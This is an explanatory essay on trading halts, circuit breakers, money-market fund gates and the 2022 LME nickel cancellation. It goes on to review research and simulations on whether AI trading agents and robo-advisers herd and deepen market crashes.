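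The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. At that rate, about 833,000 contracts had to trade before it finished. About 2.4 million had traded on each of the three previous days, so the program would have needed well over two hours on an ordinary day, but on 6 May it took 19 minutes. According to the regulators, the company had once taken more than five hours to complete a sale of this size, with people placing some of the orders by hand.

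The program sold faster because trading volume rose, but volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the first contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then resell the same contracts among themselves and volume doubles, the program sells 1,800, although no new buyer has arrived. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) describes this loop. Leveraged funds' formulas ignore price impact, but this program's formula made it sell faster as trading became more frantic.

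In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by how they behaved. The 16 high-frequency accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Investors reducing their positions sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Traders who probably sold shares at the same time bought most of the difference, which spread the fall in prices from Chicago to New York, much as index arbitrage had in 1987.

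Berman (2010), an SEC official, reports in the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that standing orders to buy E-minis fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 at 2.40 p.m. and about 1,000 some five minutes later. Yet bid-ask spreads stayed very tight as prices plunged. A person watching spreads, as Betterment's staff did after the Brexit vote, would have seen little reason to intervene.

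At 2.45.28 p.m., the exchange's computer paused trading in the E-mini under a safeguard called Stop Logic. The safeguard applies when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise push the price beyond a set range, which at the time was six index points, or roughly half a percent. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out none of them. It then restarted trading with an auction, like the one that opens each day. Prices steadied, and by 3.08 p.m. the futures were nearly back to their level before the plunge.

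The seller's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the remaining 40,000 into a rising market by 2.51 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The market could evidently absorb the order once buyers were present. It is less certain that the pause brought them back, since prices had dropped so far that some might have returned anyway.

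### Pauses that didn't match

Individual shares had their worst minutes after the futures had begun to recover. Many trading firms paused trading, automatically or manually, at different times. Some told Berman's colleagues that they had reached their loss limits, and others that they suspected the prices on their screens were errors. Each firm had a sensible reason to stop, but because so many stopped, almost nobody was left to buy.

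Between 2.40 and 3 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from those at 2.40. Procter & Gamble was down 23% at one point, and buyers across the whole market wanted less than $25 million of its shares at that price. A minute later it was down 36%. Exchanges responded by testing a common pause in trading for any large company's shares whose price moved 10% within five minutes. The pause worked in about a dozen cases over the next few months, though Berman says it treats a symptom.

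Researchers still disagree about the cause of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues cite the data firm Nanex, which argues that the big seller only waited for buyers to accept its price and so couldn't have driven the market down. They also cite Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which take whatever price is available. Another study found that trading was already unusually one-sided hours before the crash.

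The role of high-frequency traders is also in dispute. In an earlier draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders didn't trigger the crash but made prices more volatile. In the published paper, the researchers emphasise that the traders' pattern of trading didn't change as prices fell. Both findings can be true, because a trader who always resells within seconds can deepen a fall without doing anything unusual.

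The official report found no manipulation, according to a New York Times article quoted by Mother Jones (2010). In 2015, however, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. How much his orders contributed is doubtful, but if they contributed at all, one badly designed program does not fully explain the crash.

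### China's circuit breaker and the magnet effect

China began 2016 with a new market-wide circuit breaker, an automatic halt triggered by a set move in prices. If an index of 300 large companies moved 5% from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7%, the market closed for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator withdrew the mechanism that evening.

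Each time, the 15-minute pause did not bring back enough buyers, and prices fell from the first limit to the second within minutes of reopening. Many observers blamed the magnet effect, in which investors who fear being locked in sell as the price nears the limit, which pushes the price down to it. Wang, Kim and colleagues examined both days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and also judged the breakers a failure.

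*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the effect doesn't require panic. In the paper's model, investors disagree about what shares are worth, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more. This borrowing is safe while the market is open, because the optimists can sell and repay if prices fall. They can't sell once the market closes, so a large fall before it reopens could leave them owing more than their shares are worth.

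Optimists must repay their loans before the circuit breaker closes the market. They can sell only to pessimists, so the price when it closes must be one a pessimist will pay, even if pessimists own little of the market. Without the circuit breaker, optimists could have kept their positions and the price would have been higher.

Investors anticipate a market closure before prices reach the limit, and this can push prices closer to it. Suppose that shares closed at 100 the previous day and the market shuts if they fall to 93. They would trade at 96 if investors were sure the market would stay open. If investors see a 20% chance of closure, the price is about 95.4, the probability-weighted average of 96 and 93. If they come to see a 60% chance, the price drops to 94.2 without any news about the companies. Because the lower price is closer to the limit, closure then seems even more likely.

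The model predicts that as prices approach the limit, volatility rises sharply, large falls become more likely than large rises, and trading surges. Chen and colleagues report that market data support these predictions. In an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that a circuit breaker tends to lower prices and make a halt more likely. Closing the market hurts investors who trade to share risk but can help those who would otherwise gamble on mistaken beliefs.

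The magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt, explains the speed of the falls in Chinese share prices in January 2016 better than their cause. Investors were worried about a weaker currency, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The main indexes fell about 5% on 11 January, after regulators had suspended the circuit breaker, and were lower still by the end of the month.

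US circuit breakers also pause trading for 15 minutes, but their limits are 7% and 13%, and the market closes for the day only after a fall of 20%. They halted trading four times in March 2020, and prices never reached the second limit. After the first pause, US shares had to fall another 6.5% to trigger a second one, whereas in China a further fall of only 2.1% closed the market for the day. Investors in New York therefore had much less reason to hurry to sell when trading resumed. Even so, in an MIT Sloan article, Chen asks whether the market needed so many pauses during a major economic shock.

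Halts can also stop a run. Bongaerts, De Luca and colleagues (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare share markets with banks, where people may withdraw only because they expect others to. A halt can interrupt selling driven by the same expectation, but regulators have little guidance on where to set the limits. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests triggering halts when volatility, rather than price, reaches a set level. In its model, this weakens the magnet effect because investors no longer have a fixed price to race towards.

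### Gates that no fund closed

Prime money-market funds make short-term loans to banks and companies, and their investors can withdraw on any day. Many businesses keep cash in them. There was a run on these funds in 2008. In 2014 the SEC adopted rules meant to prevent another run, and the rules took effect in October 2016.

The rules depended on a fund's weekly liquid assets, which are cash, certain government debt and anything else that turns into cash within a week. If these dropped below 30% of the fund's total assets, its board could close a "gate" and stop withdrawals for up to ten working days, or charge a fee of up to 2%. Two of the five SEC commissioners voted against the reform. One of them, Kara Stein, warned that investors would rush to leave before a gate closed.

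When a fund pays departing investors from its liquid assets, each withdrawal reduces the liquid share of what remains. This can trigger a limit on withdrawals for the investors who stay. Suppose the limit is tied to a liquid share of 30%, and the fund has 100 of assets, 40 of them liquid. After withdrawals of x, the liquid share is (40 − x)/(100 − x), which reaches 30% when x is 14.3. If only 35 were liquid at the start, withdrawals of 7.1 would be enough.

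Investors earn little extra by staying in a prime fund. Suppose it pays 0.24 percentage points a year more than a fund that holds only government debt, or 0.02 points a month. A 1% chance of a 2% withdrawal fee costs the investor 0.02 points on average, which cancels a month of extra interest. A company that has to pay wages next week may consider any chance of withdrawals being blocked too high.

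In the two weeks from 9 March 2020, institutions such as companies and pension funds withdrew $96 billion from institutional prime money market funds, about 30% of the funds' assets. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that withdrawals were faster at funds with fewer weekly liquid assets, and accelerated as a fund's share of these assets neared the 30% threshold. A fund whose liquid share was 6.5 percentage points lower had additional withdrawals of roughly 1% of its assets each day.

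Investors might have left these funds because the funds were short of cash, not because they feared a gate. Li and colleagues tested this with daily liquid assets, a measure of how much a fund can turn into cash within a day. Investors worried about a cash shortage should have cared more about this measure, but they didn't respond to it, and it had no bearing on gates or fees. The researchers also looked at the 2008 run, which was about as large and as fast but happened before the rule existed. In that run, withdrawals didn't accelerate as funds' weekly liquid assets neared 30%.

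Another difficulty is that withdrawals use up liquid assets, so a low share of them may be a result of the run. Cipriani and La Spada (2020), in *Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs*, therefore used each fund's average share from late 2019, before the run began. A share 10 percentage points lower led to additional daily withdrawals of 1.1% of assets.

Their comparison of dollar funds based outside the United States provides even stronger evidence. European rules allowed some of these funds, but not others, to impose gates and fees, though both kinds served the same investors. The funds that couldn't impose them lost 1.3 percentage points less a day, even though their rules required only half as much in weekly liquid assets. If investors had simply feared illiquid funds, these funds should have lost more.

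Cipriani and La Spada found no sign that ordinary savers watched the threshold, but these savers did leave funds run by companies whose institutional clients were leaving. By frightening professional treasurers, the rule probably led people who had never heard of it to withdraw too.

No fund suspended withdrawals. Only one institutional fund fell below the 30% threshold, and its board imposed neither a gate nor a fee. Investors kept withdrawing money, and in July the fund decided to shut down. The harm came from the possibility that boards would impose a gate or fee, and a board's good judgement could do little to prevent it.

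On 18 March, the Federal Reserve announced loans to banks that bought assets from the funds, and the lending began on 23 March. Withdrawals soon stopped. The Fed was also buying Treasuries at the time, which makes it harder to see what the loans achieved. Li and colleagues compared US funds with offshore dollar funds that held similar assets but weren't eligible. Money returned much faster to the US funds, so the loans probably helped.

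In 2023 the SEC abolished the gates that had let money market funds block withdrawals for up to two weeks, and it stopped tying withdrawal fees to a fund's liquid assets. It also raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50% of a fund's total assets. Institutional prime funds must now generally charge departing investors a fee on any day when net withdrawals exceed 5% of assets. The fee reflects the cost of selling assets to pay those investors, so they can no longer pass that cost on to the investors who stay.

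### Nickel in March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) didn't announce in advance when it would halt trading. The price of nickel had been rising since Russia, a large producer, invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It rose from about $29,000 a tonne on Friday 4 March to about $48,000 at Monday's close, and passed $100,000 early on Tuesday.

Much of the buying came from traders who had sold nickel short and were losing money. The largest was Tsingshan, a Chinese metals group, which had shorted more than 150,000 tonnes, mostly through banks. Each $1,000 rise in the price per tonne costs a short position of 150,000 tonnes $150 million. Monday's rise alone caused a loss of almost $3 billion, which the banks wanted in cash.

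A margin spiral can therefore push prices up as well as down. A short seller who can't meet a margin call has to buy the metal back, which raises the price and triggers margin calls for other short sellers. Higher prices also made the nickel Tsingshan produced more valuable, but that gain brought in no immediate cash, and most of its nickel wasn't a type the exchange accepted for delivery. British pension schemes had much the same problem that autumn.

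The LME suspended trading at 8.15 a.m. on Tuesday. Around midday it announced that it was also cancelling every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. Its managers gave two main reasons. They believed the price no longer had any connection with the market for physical nickel. And if the trades stood, the exchange's clearinghouse would have had to demand almost $20 billion from its members, and several might have defaulted.

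The suspension prevented new trades, while the cancellation took profits away from people who had already traded. For example, a trader who owned nickel and sold it on Tuesday at $80,000 a tonne owned it again after the cancellation, at Monday's price of $48,000, and couldn't sell. When trading resumed on 16 March with daily price limits, nickel fell by the maximum for several days in a row. A short seller who had bought back at $80,000 gained as much from the cancellation as the owner lost.

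The hedge fund Elliott claimed about $456 million from the London Metal Exchange (LME), and the trading firm Jane Street claimed about $15 million. They argued that the LME had exceeded its powers, acted irrationally and failed to consult those who would lose. In November 2023 the High Court in London rejected both claims. It held that the LME's rules gave the exchange wide power to cancel trades in a disorderly market, and that the exchange could consider the threatened defaults. Elliott appealed, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in October 2024.

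The courts decided whether the cancellation was lawful, not whether it was wise. Clearinghouses hold members' money to cover defaults, and the LME might have suspended trading without cancelling any trades. It would then have needed another way to handle the margin calls, such as calculating them from an earlier price. But managers had only hours to decide, and a wrong guess might have bankrupted firms that had made no bet on nickel.

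The UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined the LME £9.2 million in 2025 for poor controls. It found that only junior staff were on duty in the early hours and that they hadn't been trained to recognise a disorderly market. They switched off the automatic price bands that were supposed to slow extreme moves, which made the crisis worse before a later human override ended it.

Few traders expected the LME to cancel nickel trades, so few acted ahead of it. But some later avoided the market because the exchange might take back their profits, and nickel trading remained thin into 2023. The LME has since set fixed daily price limits for its main metals, so traders now know roughly when it will intervene.

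### When a stop makes sellers run

A stop on trading or withdrawals harms investors more the longer it lasts and the sooner they need cash. A five-second halt does almost no harm, even to someone with urgent bills. A gate lasting ten working days could leave a company unable to pay its staff, so even a small chance of one can be enough to make its treasurer withdraw the company's money. A well-known trigger is therefore more likely to cause a run when the stop is long, because investors have more reason to get out before it begins.

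Keeping the trigger for a halt secret doesn't solve the problem of investors selling ahead of it. In October 1987, traders sold after the SEC's chairman mentioned a possible halt. Leaving the decision to people doesn't reliably help either. Fund boards were free to keep allowing withdrawals, but investors fled because they couldn't be sure the boards would. Investors also rushed to sell before China's limits took effect, although those limits left no room for judgement. Discretion is most useful against a danger that the rule-makers didn't foresee, which is what the LME's managers believed they faced. But when an exchange uses discretion to cancel trades, people become warier of trading there again.

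A halt of any length provides no cash for margin calls or wages. The Fed's loans gave money-market funds cash, while gates could only have stopped investors from withdrawing it. The nickel suspension gave Tsingshan's banks time to remove some of the pressure to buy, as they agreed to hold off on further margin calls while they arranged credit. The right length for a halt therefore depends on who has to act before trading resumes. Computers needed seconds to return to the E-mini market in 2010, but some British pension schemes still hadn't delivered cash to their LDI funds after 13 working days.

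## Do AI agents herd more or less than people?

Anyone who knew the instruction behind the large sell order in the 2010 flash crash could work out the program's next trade. A trained AI agent has no such instruction. Its developers give it examples, or rewards and penalties, and adjust its internal numbers until its answers score well. No formula like L(L − 1)Ar gives the size of its next order, so nobody can calculate in advance whether it will raise or lower the loop gain. Researchers have to put it in a market and observe it, as they do with people.

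In this research, "herding" covers two behaviours. Investors may copy other people's trades and ignore what they know, or they may all make the same trade because they read the same information in the same way, as the Chilean savers did when they followed one adviser. Either can leave a market with only sellers. An agent that never copies anyone can still herd in the second way, by selling when all the others do.

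### A fund that may fail

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, put AI agents in much the same position as the companies that held money-market funds in March 2020. A fund has 50 investors, of whom 20 never leave. Each of the other 30 can redeem now and receive 1, or stay. To pay 1 to someone who leaves, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss. Their return also depends on the fund's strength, a number between 0 and 1. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

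2 × strength × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

Everyone should redeem at a strength below 0.5 and stay at a strength above about 0.77, whatever the others do. In between, the best choice depends on what the others choose, so in theory either everyone or no one could redeem. At a strength of 0.6, for example, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems but only 0.79 if the other 29 all do.

The researchers tested two kinds of agent. Q-learning agents learn by trial and error. Each estimates the payoffs from staying and redeeming at each level of strength, and after every round it combines 90% of the old estimate with 10% of the latest payoff. It chooses at random less and less often over 500,000 rounds. The other agents were large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The researchers described the game to DeepSeek's R1 model in a separate request for each of the 30 investors, and the model answered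 each request once, without practice.

When the fund's return was certain, the Q-learning agents all redeemed if the fund's strength was below about 0.56 and all stayed if it was above. The language models agreed with one another when the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong, but split in the middle range, although all 30 had the same instructions. In their written reasoning, some assumed that the others would settle on the best outcome for everyone, some that the others would play it safe, and some that each was equally likely to stay or redeem. As a result, the language models redeemed more than the Q-learning agents over most of the middle range.

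The order reversed when the fund could fail. In this version, the fund pays double with a probability equal to its strength and otherwise pays nothing, so the average return is unchanged. The language models calculated the average return and behaved as before. The Q-learning agents kept redeeming at strengths up to about 0.85, well into the range where staying is better even if everyone else leaves.

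They learn this from streaks of failures. At a strength of 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average if nobody redeems. One failure lowers an agent's estimate from 1.6 to 1.44, and five in a row lower it to 0.94, less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of five failures in a row is about 1 in 3,000, so over thousands of rounds most agents will have such a streak. An agent that then stops staying rarely sees the good payoffs that would correct its estimate, and its departure makes staying less rewarding for the others. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's example of a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

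These runs depend on how the agents are trained. When a failed fund paid back 0.75 instead of nothing, with the same average return, the Q-learning agents stopped redeeming from funds that were strong enough to survive a full run. Agents that gave less weight to the latest payoff also started running later. A regulator who knew only that a firm used Q-learning couldn't tell how easily its agents would run.

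Giving each agent its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fund's strength made the language models more predictable. They all reasoned that investors with a low reading would redeem and investors with a high one would stay. At a strength of 0.55, 16 agents redeemed and 14 stayed because their readings differed. The models redeemed less when the prompt described an abstract choice between actions A and B than when it described a fund. Anand and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback has made the models cautious about money.

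The researchers compared the agents with economic theory and used no human subjects, so their results can't show whether either kind of agent runs more than people do. They recommend circuit breakers, but the simulated fund has none.

### Traders who ignore the crowd

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) compare AI agents directly with people. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, using language models in place of the original subjects, 32 professionals from financial institutions in London.

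In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint, white for 100 or blue for 0, which is right 70% of the time. Traders act one after another and can see all earlier trades. Before each trade, everyone states what they would do with a white hint and with a blue one, so a trader who would buy in both cases is ignoring the hint. If most earlier trades were purchases, that trader is following the crowd.

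The experiment has two main versions. In one, a computer adjusts the price fully after each trade, so traders always do best to follow their own hint. In the other, the computer sets prices as if most trades were random, so the price lags behind the information in the trades and copying the crowd can be profitable. The table gives the percentage of decisions of each type, averaged over four language models. Its last column comes from a variation in which the researchers told the models when copying would be profitable.

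| Decision | People, full price adjustment | AI, full price adjustment | People, slow price | AI, slow price | AI told when to copy, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the hint | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 | 18.7 |
| Follows one colour, doesn't trade on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 | 21.9 |
| Ignores the hint and trades with the crowd | 4.9 | 0 | 6.2 | 0 | 47.4 |
| Ignores the hint and trades against the crowd | 8.9 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 6.6 |
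| Ignores the hint when there is no clear crowd | 5.2 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Never trades | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 | 0 |

The models herded five or six percentage points less than the professionals, who hardly herded themselves. The professionals were much more likely than the models to refuse to trade, which in a crisis can do as much harm as copying others because it removes buyers. The breakdown of the human decisions comes from Hansen and Lee (2026), who presented the same work at a Bank of Finland conference in June.

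The models avoided herding because they mistakenly ignored the evidence in earlier trades. In one case, the earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and passed once, and the price stood at 62. The model reasoned that the asset's expected value was 70 with a white hint and 30 with a blue one, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. But four purchases and one sale are strong evidence that the asset is worth 100. Given these trades, its expected value was 96 with a white hint and 83 with a blue one, so the model should have bought in either case.

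A trading firm would want to correct that mistake. When the researchers added a line to the prompt telling the models when copying was the best choice, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 in the experiment's currency. Asking them to act as professional traders who maximise profits had no such effect. The models differed widely in their response to the added line. Two copied the crowd in 75% of decisions, and another never did.

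Nobody knows in advance when the crowd is right in a real market, so firms could not give their agents such a reliable hint. They could, however, train agents on past profits, and those agents might learn to copy the crowd. The low rate of herding is therefore weak evidence about how agents trained to make money would behave.

The models also did badly when a familiar signal changed its meaning. With green for good news and red for bad, they traded much as before. When the researchers swapped the colours and explained the swap in the instructions, a quarter of the decisions were plain errors, such as selling on good news. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong in the version with full price adjustment, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. Familiar signals can change meaning in markets too, as when Treasuries fell along with shares in March 2020.

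All four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the June 2026 presentation still used them. More capable models may take earlier trades into account without being told to, which would make them better traders and probably make them herd more.

### Different models, similar errors

Later models may also err in the same direction without copying one another. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models from several companies on 64 descriptions of a market. The descriptions differed in the gap between price and true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions, and each model stated how much it would buy or sell.

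The researchers used regression to estimate each model's usual response to mispricing and then removed it, because two models that both buy an underpriced share aren't making a shared error. Suppose a model usually buys 10 shares when the price is $20 too low, but buys only 6 when the analysts are gloomy. The remainder is −4. If another model also buys less than usual in the same scenario, their remainders move together. The researchers measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

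Remainders matched more closely in pairs of more capable models. A pair's average capability and whether the same company made both models together explained 47% of the variation in how closely remainders matched using one measure of capability, and 58% using another. Having the same maker had no significant effect. Requiring banks to buy their models from different companies might therefore achieve less than regulators expect.

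The match matters because independent errors cancel out and shared ones don't. If N models have remainders with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as N grows, while the second stays the same. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second part was 0.010. Averaging over 100 independent models would reduce the variance to 1% of its original size, but with the measured correlation it would fall only to about 48%.

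Ross and colleagues offer two possible reasons why more capable models' answers match more closely, but they tested neither. Better models may pick out the same features in what they read because their training data overlap. Or training that rewards the answers people prefer may push all of them towards a common style of response. A third possibility is that weaker models answer more erratically, and this random variation hides any similarity between them.

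The term "shared error" also needs care. The regression removes only the response to the price gap, so a sensible reaction to volatility that two good models share would count as part of the match. And the 21 pairs come from just seven models, each of which appears in six of them, so the evidence is thinner than the number of pairs suggests. (The paper's appendix lists eight models.)

To see how such agreement affects prices, the researchers simulated a market in which the true value of a share jumps from 100 to 120 and later drops to 90. They mixed language-model traders with others that bought and sold at random. The more language models there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When all the traders were language models, the average gap was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. Their agreement helped because their estimates of the share's value were all roughly right.

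Then every trader received eight comments in each round, all saying that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high and that traders should use a lower one. If a share worth 120 trades at 100, a trader who believes the comments will value the share below 100 and sell when it should buy. With only language models in the market, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas all three had always done so when the comments were harmless.

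After a price has fallen too far, agents with sound information buy, as fixed-weight investors do, which can lower the loop gain. If their information is false, the same agents sell into the fall and can raise it. Many investors made a similar mistake in October 1987, when they mistook the portfolio insurers' sales for a sign of bad news.

The test was harsh, since no comment contradicted the others and the false story lasted for all 100 rounds. The comments also told the models how to trade, so part of the failure may be due to obedience rather than poor judgement. The models were compared with random traders, who don't read comments, and human traders who saw the same eight comments every day might have been fooled too.

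### A theory of faster crises

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use a mathematical model to argue that AI can make crises faster and more severe. Investors in the model either run or stay, and a crisis occurs if the fraction who run exceeds the financial system's resilience, a number between 0 and 1. Running pays nothing, while staying costs c and earns b if there is no crisis.

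Each investor has only a rough idea of the system's resilience. An investor on the borderline between running and staying thinks the fraction of others who will run is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A system with a resilience of 0.3 survives if fewer than 30% run, so the chance of avoiding a crisis equals the resilience. Staying is worthwhile if b times the resilience exceeds c, so a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below c/b.

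AI changes this in three ways:

- AI investors have more accurate information. This doesn't move the threshold, but it makes the outcome all or nothing. Fewer investors run needlessly when the system is sound, and nearly everyone runs when it isn't.
- They draw on the same data and similar models. If this common information is accurate enough compared with what each investor knows privately, a run and no run can both be stable outcomes at the same resilience.
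- They get out faster. People who try to run succeed only with probability p, while AI investors always succeed. If AI investors are a fraction μ of the total, the threshold becomes (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ].

Suppose c/b is 0.4 and people exit half the time. A crisis occurs if resilience is below 0.2 when no investors use AI, below 0.3 when half do, and below 0.4 when all do. A shock that leaves resilience at 0.25 would cause a crisis if half or all of the investors used AI, but not if none did.

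Much of this follows from the assumption that an AI investor always manages to sell, however many others sell at the same time. In March 2020, Treasury dealers ran out of room to buy. Faster sellers would have reached that limit sooner, and some would still have been unable to sell. The model also assumes that AI investors are better informed, and it includes no data on p or μ. It has no measure of elapsed time, so the claim that AI could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours is based on how fast computers trade rather than on the equations.

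Danielsson and Uthemann also doubt that human override would help much. They argue that people can't supervise decisions made at machine speed, and that firms that keep a person in the process will lose business to firms that don't. Their argument is more convincing for trades that take seconds than for a pension fund's monthly rebalancing, where a day's delay matters little.

### Why the results differ

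Danielsson and Uthemann expect shared information to make AI investors act together. In the fund experiment, 30 copies of one model had identical information and still disagreed, while in the market simulation, false comments misled three different models. This is probably because the fund's investors knew all the numbers but not what the others would do, whereas the false comments gave everyone a direction to trade. Shared information seems to make agents act together when it points to a particular action, as a widely read sell recommendation does.

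Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate private hint, so agents that followed their hints often traded in different directions. If all the agents had received the same hint, following it would have produced identical orders, which would still not have counted as herding in the experiment. Real trading agents that read the same news and prices may be closer to that case.

Q-learning agents change their behaviour after losses, but the language models in these experiments traded much the same when Hansen and Lee changed the value of the experimental currency from nothing to £1 million a unit. An agent like that won't panic, but its owner might, as some robo-adviser clients did in 2020, and can switch it off or withdraw the money.

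None of the four studies reproduces a liquidity crisis. In the fund game, the cost of selling assets stays at 25% however many investors leave. The traders in the herding experiment can always trade one unit at the quoted price. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, an order of a given size moves the price equally on good and bad days. The theoretical model has no prices. No agent in any of the studies has borrowed money, so none faces a margin call. The studies can suggest which way agents would trade when a fall begins, but not how large the loop gain would become once buyers left.

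The best evidence on the narrower question of copying is one small experiment, in which language models from 2024 and early 2025 copied less than professionals did. We still don't know whether today's agents make the same trades at the same time more often than people do, because none of these studies gave both groups the same shared information.

### How much trading AI already does

The effect on real markets also depends on how much money the agents control. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, May 2026), a summary of the fund experiment, cites an estimate that machine-learning algorithms account for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. Older estimates for all computer trading are similar, so this figure may include many programs that only follow fixed instructions.

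The estimate also measures trading volume, much of which comes from firms that resell within seconds, so it is a poor guide to how many portfolios an AI agent could decide to sell.

Savers increasingly ask language models for financial advice, then place the trades themselves. Anand and colleagues expected agents that carry out tasks with little human supervision to expand AI's role in finance "soon", but gave no figure for the money these agents already manage.

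## Testing and regulating overrides of automated trading

No market has yet gone through a liquidity crisis with AI agents running a large share of clients' portfolios, so researchers have to simulate one to learn which brakes would work. Kohli, an independent researcher, did so in October 2026 for AI advisers that manage ordinary clients' savings and trade on their behalf.

### AI advisers in a simulated crash

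Each simulated market has 20 large US shares, cash and about 3,000 clients, each with an agent. Share prices start from real daily returns between 1990 and 2022, which Kohli cut into blocks of about 20 trading days and rejoined in random order. The agents' trades then push prices away from that path. Each client has a set percentage in shares, from 30% to 90%.

Each day, every agent forms a view of each share from recent returns, the client's circumstances, its own provider's model and information common to all AI models. It turns these views into target weights, which it updates only when the client talks to it. It then checks the portfolio's risk and immediately places any orders the check requires.

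Half the agents have a volatility target, which starts to cut exposure when share volatility exceeds roughly 20% a year. The latest day's move has a weight of 6% in the measure, so a single 5% fall lifts measured volatility from 20% to about 27%, and the rule then sells about a quarter of the client's shares. Thirty percent of agents have a drawdown rule, which halves exposure once the portfolio is 15% below its peak and restores it when the loss has shrunk to 7.5%. For a client with 60% in shares and the rest in cash, a 25% fall in share prices triggers the drawdown rule.

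Price impact grows with the square root of the amount sold. If the agents' unabsorbed sales of a stock equal a normal day's trading, the price drops by one typical daily move, and a quarter of those sales lowers it by half a typical move. Typical moves are larger in a crisis, so the same sales lower the price further. Agents with 10% of the market own about 25 days' worth of normal trading, so selling 4% of their shares equals a full day's trading.

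Kohli gave a traditional robo-adviser the same views and risk rules as the AI advisers. The robo-adviser reviews each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates, so only about one client in 21 can react immediately to a volatile day. Tail loss is the five-day fall from agents' own trades that only the worst 1% of periods exceed. With 5% of the market, the AI advisers' tail loss was 1.82 times the robo-adviser's. The margin of error was 0.79, so the true ratio could be close to one.

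Tail losses rose from 62 basis points when agents held 1% of the market to 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%. Kohli also replayed real crashes with the agents added. Agents holding 10% of the market deepened the 2020 fall in these 20 shares by 858 basis points, from 39.7% to about 48.3%. A 10% holding is large compared with portfolio insurance, which covered only 2% to 3% of US shares in 1987.

In the slower decline of 2008, the low point was 148 basis points shallower with the agents than without them, because they sold early and began buying back before prices reached the bottom. Such rules seem to do the most harm when prices fall fast.

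Most of the loss comes from agents selling at the same time because they measure the same volatility, and very little comes from a spiral. Even in Kohli's extreme version, with linear price impact, a risk rule for every agent and 20% of the market controlled by agents, the loop gain reached only 0.06, compared with 0.51 for SK Hynix in 2026. The agents also have no debts, so they never face the margin calls that kept hedge funds and pension schemes selling.

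### Changing the rules or changing the AI provider

Kohli ran each remedy on the same simulated markets with and without it, with agents holding 5% of the market.

| Remedy | Change in tail loss | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten AI providers of equal size | about 0% | 5 |
| Much more personal advice for each client | +6% | 3 |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% | 6 |
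| Capping agents' total trading on heavy days | −35% | 4 |
| Varying the settings of the risk rules | −52% | 6 |
| The last three together | −63% | 4 |

Spreading clients across providers does nothing to reduce market-wide selling. The agents' stock picks mostly move money from one share to another, so even a million identical picks produce little net selling of the whole market. The risk rules do produce net selling, and they work the same way whichever provider made the model.

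Provider diversity helps when one provider fails. A false, pessimistic signal caused a fall of 105 basis points when it went to a provider with 80% of the agents, but only 19 basis points when it went to one of ten equal providers. Diversity made no difference when the false signal reached every provider.

The best remedy also depends on which rule the agents follow. When all agents had volatility targets, varying the settings cut tail losses by 65%, while slower trading cut them by 19%. When all had drawdown rules, slower trading cut them by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect. Different clients already reach the 15% loss at different times because they hold different percentages in shares.

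Varying the settings gives clients with the same tolerance for risk different protection. One might have a volatility target of 10% and another 14%, and in a crisis the second would sell later. Kohli finds that the three remedies together have no measurable cost to clients on average, but a client with the wrong setting could still be worse off. A firm would have to justify the difference under rules that require advice to suit each client.

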